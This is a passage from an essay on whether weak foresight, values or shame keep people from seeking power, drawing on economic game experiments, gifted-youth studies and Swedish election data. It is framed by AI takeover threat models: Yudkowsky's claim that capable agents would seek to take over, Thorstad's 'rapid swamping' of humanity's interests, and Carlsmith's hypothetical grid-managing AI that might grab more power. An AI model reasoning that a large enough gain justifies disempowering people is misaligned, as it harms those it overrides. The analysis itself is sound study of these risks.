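Byrnes thinks approval also explains how people carry out long plans. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years might sign up for a chemistry class now. The student has never been a doctor, so past experience of the job cannot have rewarded the choice. Extreme patience is not a plausible explanation either, because in the model Turner and colleagues use, a reward 15 years away counts for only about 0.4% of its value if each step is a day and $\gamma$ is 0.999. Byrnes concludes that something must be rewarding the student today, and that it is almost always approval, real or imagined.

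He thinks saving for a car works the same way. The saver feels proud from the start and probably tells friends how it is going, so the three months are not just an unpleasant wait for a later benefit.

If this is right, people can plan far ahead when people they admire would approve of the first step. That is one reason to doubt that humans are restrained because they aren't smart or reflective enough, an explanation Byrnes rejects. Somebody who can organize 15 years of medical study could presumably organize 15 years of local politics. However, medical schools tell students what to do next after they pass each exam, and nobody gives aspiring mayors a similar timetable. So a medical student may have enough willpower for a political career but still not see how to build one.

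Byrnes's account of reflection gives a second reason. He thinks the desires people are proud of mostly come from Approval Reward, while most other built-in rewards produce urges. When people reflect, they can plan against their urges in favour of the desires they approve of, as when somebody decides to keep no biscuits in the house. On this view, more reflection would make Ruth better at being the sort of person her friends and heroes admire, rather than more ruthless, and she would become more ambitious only if they admired ambition.

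I would not put much weight on "almost always", though. The student may like chemistry, fear ending up poor, or have parents who pay for the course and check attendance. Approval could be one of several rewards that keep a long plan going, and it would still help explain why people abandon plans that nobody they know would admire.

### People who feel little approval or shame

Byrnes thinks sociopaths have very little Approval Reward and little sympathy. This would lead them to follow norms only when doing so benefits them, and to keep looking for exceptions they can exploit. He guesses that about 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms, and that the rest are "sociopaths and similar". His main example of what such people can do is a former boss he calls a high-functioning sociopath, who now runs research at a major American university.

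It is less clear whether such people would seek more power than others. They would lack shame, which restrains most people, but also much of the desire for admiration that motivates ambition. Byrnes suggests that they care little for prestige, though a separate drive to dominate others may be strong in some of them. They would also lack the daily pride that, in his view, gets a student through medical school. So his theory seems to predict that they would grab power when it is within reach but rarely work towards it for 15 years. His old boss does not fit this very well, since it usually takes a long career to become the head of a university's research. Perhaps he enjoyed dominating people at every stage, or wanted prestige for what it could get him.

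People who score high on measures of psychopathy are a poor guide to what a careful planner without scruples would do, because many of them are not careful planners. The best-known checklist, developed by Robert Hare, covers callousness and lack of remorse, but also impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals. People with high scores are far more common in prison than outside. Byrnes suspects that callousness and impulsivity can have the same cause, an unusually low level of physical arousal, which would make it even harder to find one without the other.

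Successful sociopaths are a misleading sample for the opposite reason. We don't hear about equally ruthless people who were repeatedly sacked. A fair study would measure callousness and planning ability separately in young adults, then follow their careers. If scruples hold good planners back, the callous ones should try to gain power more often than those with ordinary consciences. The study would need to count failed attempts too, because colleagues may stop helping somebody who has betrayed them.

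Even if people without a conscience were much more likely to gain power, most powerful people would still have ordinary consciences. Suppose 1% of people feel no shame and hold 5% of the top jobs. Each of them would be about five times as likely as anyone else to have such a job, but people who do feel shame would still hold the other 95%. In that case, having a conscience would make power harder to get, but it clearly would not stop people from wanting it.

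The restraint of ordinary people also limits what people without it can do. Byrnes asks what stops the people who count votes in an election from taking bribes. He doubts that checks and balances could do this alone, since the people who run the checks could also be bribed. If most clerks value honesty for its own sake, they can catch the few who don't. Election clerks also know better than anyone how to cheat, so if ignorance were the main thing keeping people honest, they should be among the least trustworthy people in the country. Audits and the threat of prison explain some of their honesty, but probably not all of it.

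### Would the objection survive greater ability?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued the opposite side in a 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. People often told him that some human had done impressive work without trying to take over everything. He replied that one has to look at that person's particular mind and circumstances to see why they stopped where they did, and that those conditions would not hold for a more general and powerful agent. He was talking about AI, but the warning also applies to people, so Ruth's good behaviour as a bus driver is limited evidence about what she would do with a much better mind and an army.

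Ngo suggested that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles what their ancestors did within their tribes. When another participant raised the differences between men and women, Yudkowsky answered that a female version of himself would also try to save the world or take it over. In his view, some men do this for reasons unrelated to intelligence, but men and women who are smart enough follow the same reasoning. He named Anna Salamon as an example.

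This is close to a pure statement of the foresight hypothesis, but there is very little evidence for it. Yudkowsky was describing himself and people he knew, many of whom had met because they already shared his concerns. Trying to save the world is also different from trying to rule it, though both can require some of the same resources.

His general warning is stronger, and Carlsmith's employee who considers hacking the payment system shows why. In the earlier invented numbers, the money is worth 100 to her, a failed attempt minus 60 and her present life 10. If she also strongly dislikes stealing, with an inhibition of 80, she would not attempt the theft at even odds. But if she becomes a better planner and raises her chance of success to 90%, the attempt is worth 12 to her, slightly more than her present life, and she steals the money even though her values have not changed. An inhibition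 of 95 would stop her from stealing it even if success were certain, but she would go ahead at even odds if she found a plan that brought her something worth 200.

Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for an extreme version of this in AI systems, in which an agent could achieve so much of some goal that it would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. He thinks that people who expect AI systems to be like this have not given enough reason for it. A large enough gain could also outweigh a person's moral objection if the objection has finite weight and is not a true side constraint, which no gain can outweigh. Someone with better foresight will find more plans that offer such a gain.

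Swamping is less likely in people than one would expect from the numbers, for two reasons. Each extra dollar matters less to the employee than the last, so a prize worth twice as much to her might have to be many times larger. A bigger theft would also normally hurt more people, which should increase her inhibition. But this second effect may be weak, since the students in the Big Robber Game took money from 16 people, although they mostly shared money when only one other person was involved.

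Shame is also a weak restraint because a clever person can learn to avoid it. Ruth could ask somebody else to send the complaint, persuade herself that the councillor secretly wants to resign, or find new friends. A reader who commented on Byrnes's essay reported replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character of their own choosing. Afterwards they felt proud of things they did for their own benefit, which had almost never happened before. That is one anonymous anecdote, but powerful people do something similar when they surround themselves with flatterers. Greater ability might therefore weaken a person's objection without changing what they set out to value.

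### The murder nobody considers

Ruth has at least thought about the complaint. She has never thought of killing the councillor, although this would also open up the seat. The reason might be her values, a habit of not searching for such plans, or a lack of foresight.

A lack of foresight probably doesn't explain Ruth's restraint, if foresight means the ability to notice that she could kill a rival. Anyone who watches detective dramas knows that people kill their rivals. Ruth would quickly think of a murder if she had to write an episode about a by-election, but she doesn't look for such plans in ordinary life.

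Carlsmith, who credits the murder example to Ben Garfinkel, expects sociopaths in violent and lawless places to consider murder much more often. If so, the habit of not considering it depends partly on what is likely to benefit the person, and could change if Ruth's circumstances changed. He also accepts that a tendency to rule out certain plans may be best understood as part of what an agent wants. He says the line between not considering a plan and rating it very badly is blurry.

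He is more doubtful about a habit that keeps an agent from noticing plans it would want. His example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid and has come to care only about supplying one of two towns. It understands the world well enough to see that gaining more power would help, but it never considers doing so. Its planning would have to keep skipping over something useful that it could recognize, which strikes him as "a delicate dance". Similarly, one frank conversation might be enough to end such a habit in a person.

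Yet not looking for harmful means has some merit. Carlsmith mentions Yudkowsky's advice to build AI systems that never search for ways to kill you, rather than systems that search and find none. Most of us would want the same from our colleagues. If a man considers every year whether to murder his boss, the boss is safe only as long as the man keeps deciding against it.

A person's reaction when somebody points out the plan would tell us most of what we want to know. If Ruth is horrified by the idea of killing the councillor, and stays horrified however much she would gain, her values were restraining her all along, and not thinking about murder just saved her time. If she agrees that it would work and buys poison, her values weren't restraining her. We could then tell habit from lack of foresight if we had asked her beforehand to list every way of getting the seat, however nasty. If she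 listed murder, she could see the option but was in the habit of not looking for it. Whether the cause was habit or lack of foresight, pointing out the plan makes her seek power she would otherwise have left alone, as the foresight hypothesis predicts.

Researchers can't run this test with murder, but they could run it with something like the six-month rule on missed meetings. They would first ask residents who want a council seat to list every way of getting one. Then they would give a random half of them a dull booklet of council rules that includes the six-month rule, and count how many people in each half complained about an absent councillor. The councillor would have to be fictional, and the residents would have to believe he was real. If hardly anyone used the rule after reading about it, then ignorance of the rule was not what had held them back.

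How people learn about a plan can affect the result. If a friend suggests the complaint, Ruth learns that at least one person would not think badly of her for making it. The Big Robber Game may have done the same by permitting robbery, which on Byrnes's account would have removed much of the shame. The booklet should therefore be neutral. A second version could add that most local people think it cruel to use the rule against carers. If that sentence prevented many complaints, that would be good evidence that people care about disapproval even when they complain anonymously.

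Checking again a month later would be worthwhile, as with the proposed lottery survey. Some people who refuse at first may only be startled, and others may complain at first but feel ashamed of it within days.

### Disliking power itself

So far Ruth has objected to ways of getting the seat. She might also object to having it, even if she got it honestly. This would not be irrational. Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, but they can still rank outcomes in any order, and an agent could rank those in which it holds power near the bottom.

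We can't assume that an agent we know nothing about dislikes having power. Tarsney includes "an intrinsic aversion to power" among the final goals that high intelligence does not guarantee. An agent may be very good at working out how to get what it wants and still have no objection to power, so its intelligence alone should not reassure us. We know more about people, and can ask them or watch what they turn down, but we can infer just as little from a stranger's intelligence about whether he dislikes being in charge.

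Many people who seem to dislike power may instead dislike what comes with it. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes's current guess is that nobody has an innate aversion to leading as such, although leading can have consequences that people hate. If he is right, foresight matters more than it would for a basic dislike of power, because people can be wrong about the consequences. For example, Ruth may refuse to stand for office because she imagines residents shouting at her every week. If she sat in on a few meetings, she might change her mind because no residents came, or she might find that the shouting is worse than she thought.

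Even a basic dislike of power would compete with the other things Ruth cares about. If the dye works applied to double its discharge and nobody else would oppose it, she might take the seat even though she would hate every meeting.

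## What games show about foresight and restraint

Ruth has several reasons for leaving the absent councillor alone, and nobody watching her could separate them. Economists get around this problem by paying people to play games with fixed rules, in which everyone can know exactly what each move leads to. If good planners take less money than they could in such a game, poor foresight is unlikely to be the reason, and we can look at their goodwill or at what they expect from the other players. Games also show that looking further ahead can itself stop a person from grabbing, which the foresight hypothesis leaves out.

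### Taking or passing

Suppose Daniel and Ruth, who have never met, take turns to decide what happens to a growing sum of money. On each turn, the player can take the larger part, which ends the game, or pass.

| Turn | Who decides | Daniel's money if the player takes | Ruth's money if the player takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daniel | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Ruth | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | Daniel | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Ruth | $8 | $32 |

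If nobody ever takes, Daniel gets $64 and Ruth gets $16.

Game theorists solve this by starting at the end and working back, a method they call backward induction. On turn 4, Ruth can take $32 or pass and get $16, so she takes if she cares only about money. Daniel can predict this on turn 3. He prefers $16 to the $8 she would leave him, so he takes. Ruth can predict that on turn 2, and she prefers $8 to $4, so she takes. Daniel should therefore take $4 on the first turn, because he will get only $2 if he passes. They get $5 between them, although they could have had $80.

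Economists call this the centipede game. If Daniel passes, he may have failed to look ahead, or he may wish Ruth well. But he may have looked ahead and concluded that she will probably pass too. Passing costs him $2 if she takes at once, but lets him take $16 if she doesn't. So he can expect to earn more by passing if he thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that she will pass.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, found that students rarely took on the first turn. According to Caltech, where the experiment took place, only one of the 138 participants took at every opportunity, and nine passed even on the fourth and last turn, when passing only gave money away. McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that a few altruists could explain much of this. A selfish player who thinks the other player might be an altruist has a reason to pass early and take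 later, so the presence of a few altruists can lead selfish players to act generously for a while.

### Chess players in two countries

Chess players seem ideal for testing whether foresight makes people take, since experts plan more moves ahead than beginners. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked players play the game at tournaments. Their version had two more turns, and the players would get $256 and $64 if nobody took. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) copied this design at two American tournaments and got almost the opposite result.

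| | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 211 | 102 |
| First player took at once | 69% | 4% |
| Grandmasters who took at once | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |

The first study seems to strongly support the foresight hypothesis, that ordinary people share because they can't see the end of the game and that anyone who can see it will take at once. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (causal-methods, 2020), which reproduces the study's data, shows that 22 of the 29 International Masters, who rank just below grandmasters, also took at once, compared with only 7.5% of students.

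Levitt and colleagues tested that conclusion by measuring foresight separately. Their 206 players also played a race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by adding 10 minus the number the first player just added, which brings the total to 10, then 20, and so on. Goodwill hardly matters because one player's gain is the other's loss, and a player's expectations about the opponent hardly matter because the strategy works against anyone.

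In 57% of the races, a player reached 10 and made no mistakes after that. In a second version, players could add any number from 1 to 10, so the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 100. The reasoning is the same, but only 13% of pairs solved this version from the first move. Even professional planners can fail to work out the solution when the winning totals are no longer multiples of 10, so we should be careful about calling anyone a good planner in general.

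Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Between them, they had ten chances to take on the first turn of the centipede game, and they passed every time. Over the whole game, they took on 17% of their turns. Players who solved neither race until the last step were about as likely to pass. So skill at backward induction was not systematically related to taking.

First players who passed on turn 1 ended up with an average of $44.85, compared with the $4 they could have taken, so most of this restraint might just be accurate forecasting by people who wanted money. But 37% of those who reached the sixth and last turn also passed, even though they needed no foresight to see that this would cost them $64 and gain them nothing. They seem to have been repaying a partner who had already passed three times, and that goodwill may not extend to strangers.

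### Why the chess players disagreed

Expectations explain part of the conflict between the two studies. A player who expects others to take should usually take first, and one who expects them to pass should usually pass, so either habit can persist among equally clever people. The laboratory part of the first study supports this. *Field Centipedes*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the game ended on the first turn about ten times as often when students played chess players as when they played other students. Playing a chess player gives students a reason to expect less generosity, but it doesn't make them greedier or better at planning.

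This leaves open why experts in one place expected players to take and experts in the other expected them to pass. Taking at once may not even have been the more profitable choice in the first study. Eleven of its International Masters and Federation Masters, the next title down, passed on turn 1. In eight of those games the opponent took immediately, leaving the passer $2. In the other three, the passer took $16 on turn 3. The passers averaged $5.82, more than the $4 they gave up by passing. Eleven games are too few to prove much, but they cast some doubt on the idea that the grandmasters took because they had correctly worked out how to earn the most.

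Levitt and colleagues point to customs in tournament chess, where players sometimes agree in advance to draw when a draw suits both, or to split the prize money 60–40 whoever wins. One grandmaster explained his passing by saying of his unseen opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him." This explanation is plausible for the American players, but the study does not show that the other players had different customs.

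The American players also faced the same partner in three games, which might have encouraged them to be nice. This probably isn't the explanation either, because they did not know that further games were coming, and those who played the centipede game first took on turn 1 even less often (1.9%). An unrecorded detail in one of the experiments may have mattered, or one of the results may be unusual. Palacios-Huerta and Volij had earlier reported that footballers played almost perfectly in another kind of game. *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, by a team that again included Levitt and List, found little sign of such play among students, bridge and poker professionals, or American footballers.

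Taking at once is also a questionable mark of good reasoning. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) points out that the standard argument depends on the players believing in each other's rationality throughout the game. If Daniel passes on turn 1, which the argument rules out, Ruth may doubt that he is rational, or that he thinks she is, and decide to pass as well. Daniel can foresee her confusion, so passing in order to cause it might have been clever.

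The American study is better evidence on whether foresight removes restraint, because it measured both in the same people. The other study used chess titles as a proxy for skill at backward induction, and results from the races show that titles are a weak proxy. But we can learn little about power from either game, because taking a share of $5 gives nobody control over anyone else, and the player who takes it has no successor to worry about.

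### A throne that somebody else can take

*King of the Hill* (Dufwenberg and Van Essen, 2016) studies a game in which the risk in taking the throne is that the next player may seize it. For example, three students stand in line in front of an empty throne. The first can seize it or leave it. If he leaves it, the game ends and all three get $4. If he seizes it, the second student can leave him there or throw him off and become king, and then the third has the same choice. Whoever is king at the end gets $8, and anyone who has lost the throne gets nothing.

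The third student has nobody behind her, so she should seize the throne if the game gets that far. If the second student seized it, he or she would lose it at once, so the second student should stay put. That makes the throne safe for the first student, who should seize it, but whether he does depends on how far ahead he looks.

| How far the first student looks | What he concludes | What he does |
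|---|---|---|
| His own move | $8 is better than $4 | Seizes the throne |
| One student ahead | The next student could throw him off | Leaves it |
| Two students ahead | The next student will be too afraid of the third | Seizes the throne |

With a fourth student in the line, the second student is in the position the first held before, so a perfect planner at the front leaves the throne alone. Dufwenberg and Van Essen suggest that dictators and their ambitious ministers, or warlords and their soldiers, can be in this situation.

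Researchers asked students at the University of Alabama what they would do at each place in the line. Some played this version, and others played a similar one in which everyone still waiting could try for the throne at once. Of the 44 who played with three people and no practice, only 6 gave the perfect plan. Another 25 would seize the throne only from the last place, where nobody could take it from them. These 25 had apparently seen that the next student could take the throne from them, but not that the same risk would restrain that student.

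Other students first played an easy two-person game, which shows why someone with a single rival behind them should stay put. In the three-person game that followed, 20 of 41 (49%) gave the perfect plan, up from 14% without the practice. This is close to the counterfactual test, because the practice is unlikely to have changed anybody's values and the prizes stayed the same, yet many more people were willing to seize the throne.

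Staying put was also the cautious choice, since a student who left the throne alone couldn't lose it to the next student. Perhaps some of the 25 followed the whole argument but didn't trust the next student to follow it. If so, they were too pessimistic, because in the version with a line and no practice, at least 19 of the 21 students would have left the king alone from second place. A student in first place would have earned about $7.20 on average by seizing the throne, compared with $4 by leaving it.

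People may commonly look only one step ahead outside the laboratory too. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2024) studied contestants on the American television show The Price Is Right, who play for large prizes in a game with a definite best strategy. Many contestants seem to have thought only about beating the next player. People who look only this far ahead will often notice that a rival could take what they gain, but they may not notice that the rival also has someone to fear and so would leave them alone.

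### Three rivals and a fourth

In the next game, the danger comes from one's allies. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin consider people who can eliminate one another and cannot make binding promises. Suppose three generals have power 3, 4 and 5. Any group with more than half the total power can remove the others for good, and the survivors divide the country in proportion to their power.

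The generals' total power is 12, so a group needs more than 6, and any two generals together have enough. The general with power 3 now has a quarter of the country. If he joins the general with power 4 against the third, his share will rise to three sevenths, or about 43%. A short-sighted general would agree to this.

But the two of them would then have a combined power of 7, and the stronger, with 4, would have more than half and could remove his ally. The same is true of the other pairs. The general with power 5 would have 5 out of 8 if allied with the general with power 3, and 5 out of 9 if allied with the general with power 4. If all three generals can see this, the weaker one in each possible pair refuses to ally, so no pair forms and all three survive. They can live side by side for years even if they hate each other and each wants the whole country.

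Then a fourth general arrives with power 10. The total is now 22, so a group needs more than 11, and the original three have 12 between them. They can remove him safely, because afterwards they will be back to powers of 3, 4 and 5, and the fear that kept them peaceful before will again stop them from betraying each other. Keeping him would be far more dangerous. Even alongside the generals with 4 and 5, he would have 10 out of 19 and could remove them both. So the three of them attack him.

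An observer who had met only the first three generals might have thought they were contented. The observer could learn whether they were contented or just careful by seeing whether a safe target tempted them. Somebody who really objected to eliminating rivals would leave the fourth general alone too, at least if he were no threat.

Equal power would not protect the generals. If three generals have power 4 each, any two can remove the third, and afterwards each has half of the remaining power, which isn't enough to remove the other. Both can see that they will be safe, so foresight gives them no reason to hold back. Enforceable contracts would similarly remove the original generals' reason for restraint. If the general with power 4 could sign a treaty that truly bound him, his weaker ally could accept a 43% share without fear, and the treaty would protect only the two of them.

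People show some of this foresight. When 132 undergraduates at the University of Hawaii played a version of the game for money, with powers of 20, 35 and 45, all three players shared the prize in about 30% of the earlier games and 40% of the later ones. The most common result in the early games was one player ending up with everything. About half of the weakest players accepted an offer to join a stronger one, which often turned out badly for them. When the weakest player successfully proposed an alliance with the middle player, the middle player went on to take the whole prize 79% of the time.

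The middle players understood the game fairly well. They most often proposed a pair with the weakest player, which earned them an average of $2.84 from a $5 prize, compared with the $1.75 they would have received if all three had shared it. Looking ahead did not restrain them. It mostly helped them find a victim, because they could see that the weakest player might not be looking ahead. As the weakest players gained experience, they turned down more of these offers, and more games ended with everybody still in, so their foresight protected all three players.

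### People who will meet again

Elimination is rare in ordinary life, where people usually have to keep dealing with anyone they cheat. Suppose two taxi drivers share a rank. If neither steals the other's customers, each earns 3 a week. If one steals, he earns 5 that week and the other earns nothing. If both steal, each earns 1, because they waste time racing for fares. In a single week, each does better by stealing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

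Now suppose there is a three in four chance, every week, that both drivers will be back the week after, and that a driver who has lost customers will steal from then on. If both stay honest, each can expect 12 in total. A driver who steals in the first week gets 5, then can expect 3 more from the later weeks when both steal, for a total of 8. He gains 2 in the first week but loses 6 later. If the chance of meeting again is only one in four, honesty brings 4 and stealing about 5.3, so a driver who looks ahead will steal.

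In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) sorted participants by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play repeated games within their own group, without telling them how they had been sorted. The two groups cooperated about equally at first. Over many rounds, cooperation rose in the higher-scoring group and fell in the other. When players were less likely to keep playing together, and so had less to lose by cheating, the higher-scoring group was no longer more cooperative.

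Kindness does not explain this pattern well, since kind people would have cooperated in the shorter relationships too. When people were grouped by agreeableness, the more agreeable groups did cooperate more, but only for a while. Long-run cooperation depended on seeing that a gain now would lead to a larger loss later, and then responding consistently to what the partner did. A driver who steals once by accident, or forgets that his partner was honest last week, can set off months of retaliation.

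The participants passed up a chance to cheat a partner for a little money, which is very different from giving up power. Still, the finding goes against the simplest version of the foresight hypothesis, in which clever people exploit others more because they are better at finding chances to do so. The clever participants probably did find those chances, but they could also foresee the consequences.

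The same people might cooperate to seek power. A group that keeps its promises for years can win elections or corner a market, and its members' restraint towards each other helps make it strong. The three generals were in a similar position when they removed the fourth.

### Fighting costs more than a bargain

Fear of retaliation also supports a common argument that the strong often trade with the weak because conquest is expensive. Costa Rica has had no army since the late 1940s, but its neighbours buy its coffee instead of invading to take it. Generosity may also be a reason.

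The political scientist James Fearon made the logic precise in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two rulers dispute land worth 100. The stronger has a 70% chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 60 to the stronger and 20 to the weaker, so both would do better with any division that gives the stronger between 60 and 80. If they can both work this out, they should make a deal.

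This gives people a reason to avoid fighting, but much less reason to avoid seeking power. If the stronger ruler were certain to win at a cost of 1, he would accept no less than 99, and his neighbour would have to hand over almost everything without a fight. An observer who counted wars would think him restrained, although he had used his power to take what he wanted. A ruler who understands this also has good reason to build a larger army, even if he never expects to use it.

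Foresight can even lead to war. Fearon considers a ruler whose rival is growing stronger and can't credibly promise not to exploit that strength later. If the ruler looks only at this year, he accepts a fair division, but if he looks ten years ahead, he may attack while he still has a chance. Hobbes describes neighbours who would otherwise be content with what they have but expand for much the same reason.

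### Distrusting one's own judgement

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a person planning to seize power should fear himself as well as other people. He thinks humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are overthrowing a corrupt leader for everyone's good, and then, without having planned it, to enjoy the benefits of power as the old leader did. He explains this tendency by arguing that ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants.

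If Yudkowsky is right, someone who feels certain that the tribe would be better off with them in charge learns very little from that certainty, because people in that position usually feel it. He describes such a person as running on "corrupted hardware" and proposes an odd-sounding rule: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

The rule seems less odd when worked through with invented numbers. Suppose that out of 200 chances to seize power by cheating, 10 would really benefit everyone. A would-be leader recognises all 10, but his bias also makes 57 of the 190 harmful ones look good. He will be wrong about 57 of the 67 chances that look good to him, so he should refuse them all unless each good one does far more good than each bad one does harm. Examining each one more closely will not help much if his judgement is still biased in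 the same way.

Like Thorstad, Yudkowsky refuses to steal from banks, but he doesn't believe such prohibitions are right in themselves. He follows them because he predicts that humans who make exceptions will do terrible things. He would not ask a well-designed AI to follow them, since he thinks the tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation that such an AI would not have.

In a person like this, foresight produces something that looks exactly like a side constraint but can be less stable. Suppose our would-be leader becomes convinced that he has overcome his bias and that only 4 of the 190 harmful opportunities now fool him. By his own figures, he will be right 10 times out of 14, and the rule will start to seem superstitious to him. But he made that estimate with the judgement he was supposed to distrust, and Yudkowsky expects people to insist that their own case really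 is good and doesn't just seem so. The rule therefore works best for someone who refuses to reconsider it.

The essay offers no data on how many people reason this way, and Ruth seems unlikely to. Most people who would never stage a coup have not considered their evolutionary history. They may have absorbed the conclusion from their parents, or from films in which the well-meaning rebel becomes the next tyrant. The rule also forbids only cheating to seize power, so it gives Ruth no reason to turn down a seat she could win fairly. Yudkowsky can therefore say both that sufficiently smart people would all try to save the world, which takes resources, and that they should not steal those resources.

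### Which way foresight pushes

Suppose the parties on Ruth's council hold 3, 4 and 5 seats. Any two can outvote the third, as with the generals, but here the smallest party would willingly join one of the others. Its partner could take away its committee places, but only voters can take away its seats. If the deal goes badly, its members return to opposition. Laws that protect losers remove most of the fear that kept the generals apart, so a council member who looks further ahead will often see less danger in a bid for power than she had imagined.

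Fear of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain why so few people in peaceful countries seek power by legal means, though dictators' ministers have more reason to feel it. In an ordinary town, better foresight is more likely to discourage betrayal than ambition. Ruth will meet the same neighbours for decades. They would hold very little against her for campaigning door to door, but if she removes a man from his seat while his wife is dying, they may remember it whenever she wants their help.

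Foresight gives people the most reason for restraint when a gain is easy to lose, when the people it harms will be around to respond, and when nobody can guarantee the winner's safety. If any of these conditions changes, the same person, with the same values, may try to take more.

The effect of extra foresight also depends on who gets it. The counterfactual test improves only Ruth's planning, so it may not show what would happen if the whole town planned better. In the Hawaii game, advice to the middle player alone would probably help him pick a weaker partner to betray. If the weakest player got the same advice, she would refuse him, and all three would keep their shares.

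## Highly capable people and the pursuit of power

If poor foresight is the main reason people don't seek power, people who reason unusually well should seek it more than others do. Researchers have followed the lives of such people for decades, so we can compare them with everyone else. This comparison is a weaker test than improving one person's foresight and watching what they do with it, since able people may also want different things and get different chances. But nobody can run the stronger test.

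### What gifted children grew up to do

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow run at Vanderbilt University, has followed several groups of gifted Americans since the 1970s. Nearly all of them would have got close to full marks on a test for their own age, so the researchers found most of them by having 12- and 13-year-olds take the SAT, a university entrance test for students about five years older. Children in the most selective group scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal part, which put them in the top 1 in 10,000.

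Lubinski, Benbow and Kell's *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 people who were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13. About four decades later, 4.1% were tenured professors at major research universities, 2.4% were lawyers for large firms or organizations, and 2.3% held top executive jobs in Fortune 500 or other well-known companies. These shares are far higher than in the general population, but more than 90% of the group held none of these positions.

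The study's surveys at about age 50 let us compare people at different levels of ability. The figures below combine men and women and count executives only if they worked at Fortune 500 companies.

| Position at about 50 | Top 1 in 100 (1,159 people) | Top 1 in 200 (491 people) | Top 1 in 10,000 (334 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured at a research-intensive university | 3.4% | 5.1% | 10.8% |
| Top executive at a Fortune 500 company | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
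| Senior government post | 2.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

The ablest group was between four and five times as likely as the least selective one to produce top executives, as the foresight hypothesis predicts, but this compares only eight people with six. The ablest group was less likely to produce holders of government posts, though it had only four, and the category includes fairly senior civil servants as well as people who run things. The clearest trend is that abler groups were more likely to produce professors. Professors have some power over students and budgets, but someone who had worked out that power helps with nearly everything would probably choose a different career.

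When the researchers asked what made life worth living, 68% of the men and 75% of the women in the most able group mentioned their families. Only 18% of the men and 25% of the women mentioned work. About a quarter of the women and fewer than a tenth of the men would not work 40 hours a week even in their ideal job. Men put more weight than women on a high income, taking risks and making an impact, but men and women were about equally satisfied with their lives.

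These answers suggest that many of them would give up only so much for a career, as Ruth would for a council seat, but not that anyone objected to power. They were also 50 when they answered, and by then someone who had once hoped to be a senator might sincerely say that family had always come first.

Values measured in childhood avoid that problem, because a 13-year-old can't be making excuses for a career that hasn't happened yet. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that mathematical and verbal scores at 13, together with a questionnaire called the Study of Values, predicted what kind of eminence people would achieve 35 years later. One of the six kinds of interest the questionnaire covers, the "political", is an interest in power. However, the finding concerns the fields in which people became eminent, not how much power they sought.

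The researchers also followed 714 students who were starting doctorates at leading American science and engineering departments in 1992. After 25 years, some were leaders in their fields, such as full professors, chief executives or senior government scientists. Early in graduate school, these people had shown small to moderate differences from the others in interests, values and personality. They also focused more exclusively on their careers and preferred to work longer hours. All the students had been clever enough to get into the same departments, so this is fairly good evidence that wanting to lead makes a difference among people of similar ability.

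The weakest point is the ability that the researchers selected for. An SAT question specifies exactly what to find and has one right answer. Ruth has to guess which of twelve councillors will still support her after a bad story in the local newspaper. Someone could be brilliant at the first kind of problem and ordinary at the second, much as strong chess players often failed the less familiar version of the race to 100. The range of ability is also limited, since the cut-offs for the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 10,000 are only about 21 IQ points apart. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about people enhanced beyond the present human range.

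### Standing for the council in Sweden

Ruth would have an easier time in Sweden, which has about 13,000 municipal council seats, nearly all part-time. Anyone who wants one joins a party and tries to get a good place on its list of candidates. Most people who campaign for personal votes spend less than $600, and their party or outside donors usually pay. Seats are limited, but finding out how to stand takes very little foresight.

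In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues linked records of everyone who stood for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010 to data on the whole population. For men born between 1951 and 1980, they also had scores from the tests the military gave conscripts at about 18. On the cognitive test, mayors scored an average of 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament 0.84. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of parliament did better than about 80% of men.

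That leaves a fifth of Swedish men, or hundreds of thousands of people, who scored higher than the average member of parliament. Parliament has only 349 seats, so nearly all of these men would have stayed out even if every one had been desperate to get in. It is therefore more useful to ask who tried to get in.

The study's best figures for this come from a measure of earning power that includes women. It compares each person's income with the incomes of people of the same sex and similar age and education who do the same kind of work in the same place.

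| Group | Earning power above the population average (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Stood for a municipal council but did not win | 0.19 |
| Won a council seat | 0.58 |
| Mayors | about 1.0 |
| Members of parliament | about 1.4 |

About 200,000 people stood for office over the period and about 50,000 won, so candidates overall were only about 0.3 standard deviations above average. The cognitive and leadership scores show a similar pattern. Ability seems to matter much less for whether people stand than for how far they then rise, partly because parties promote able people. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the candidates whom parties put first on their lists had the highest scores, and that scores were generally lower further down the list.

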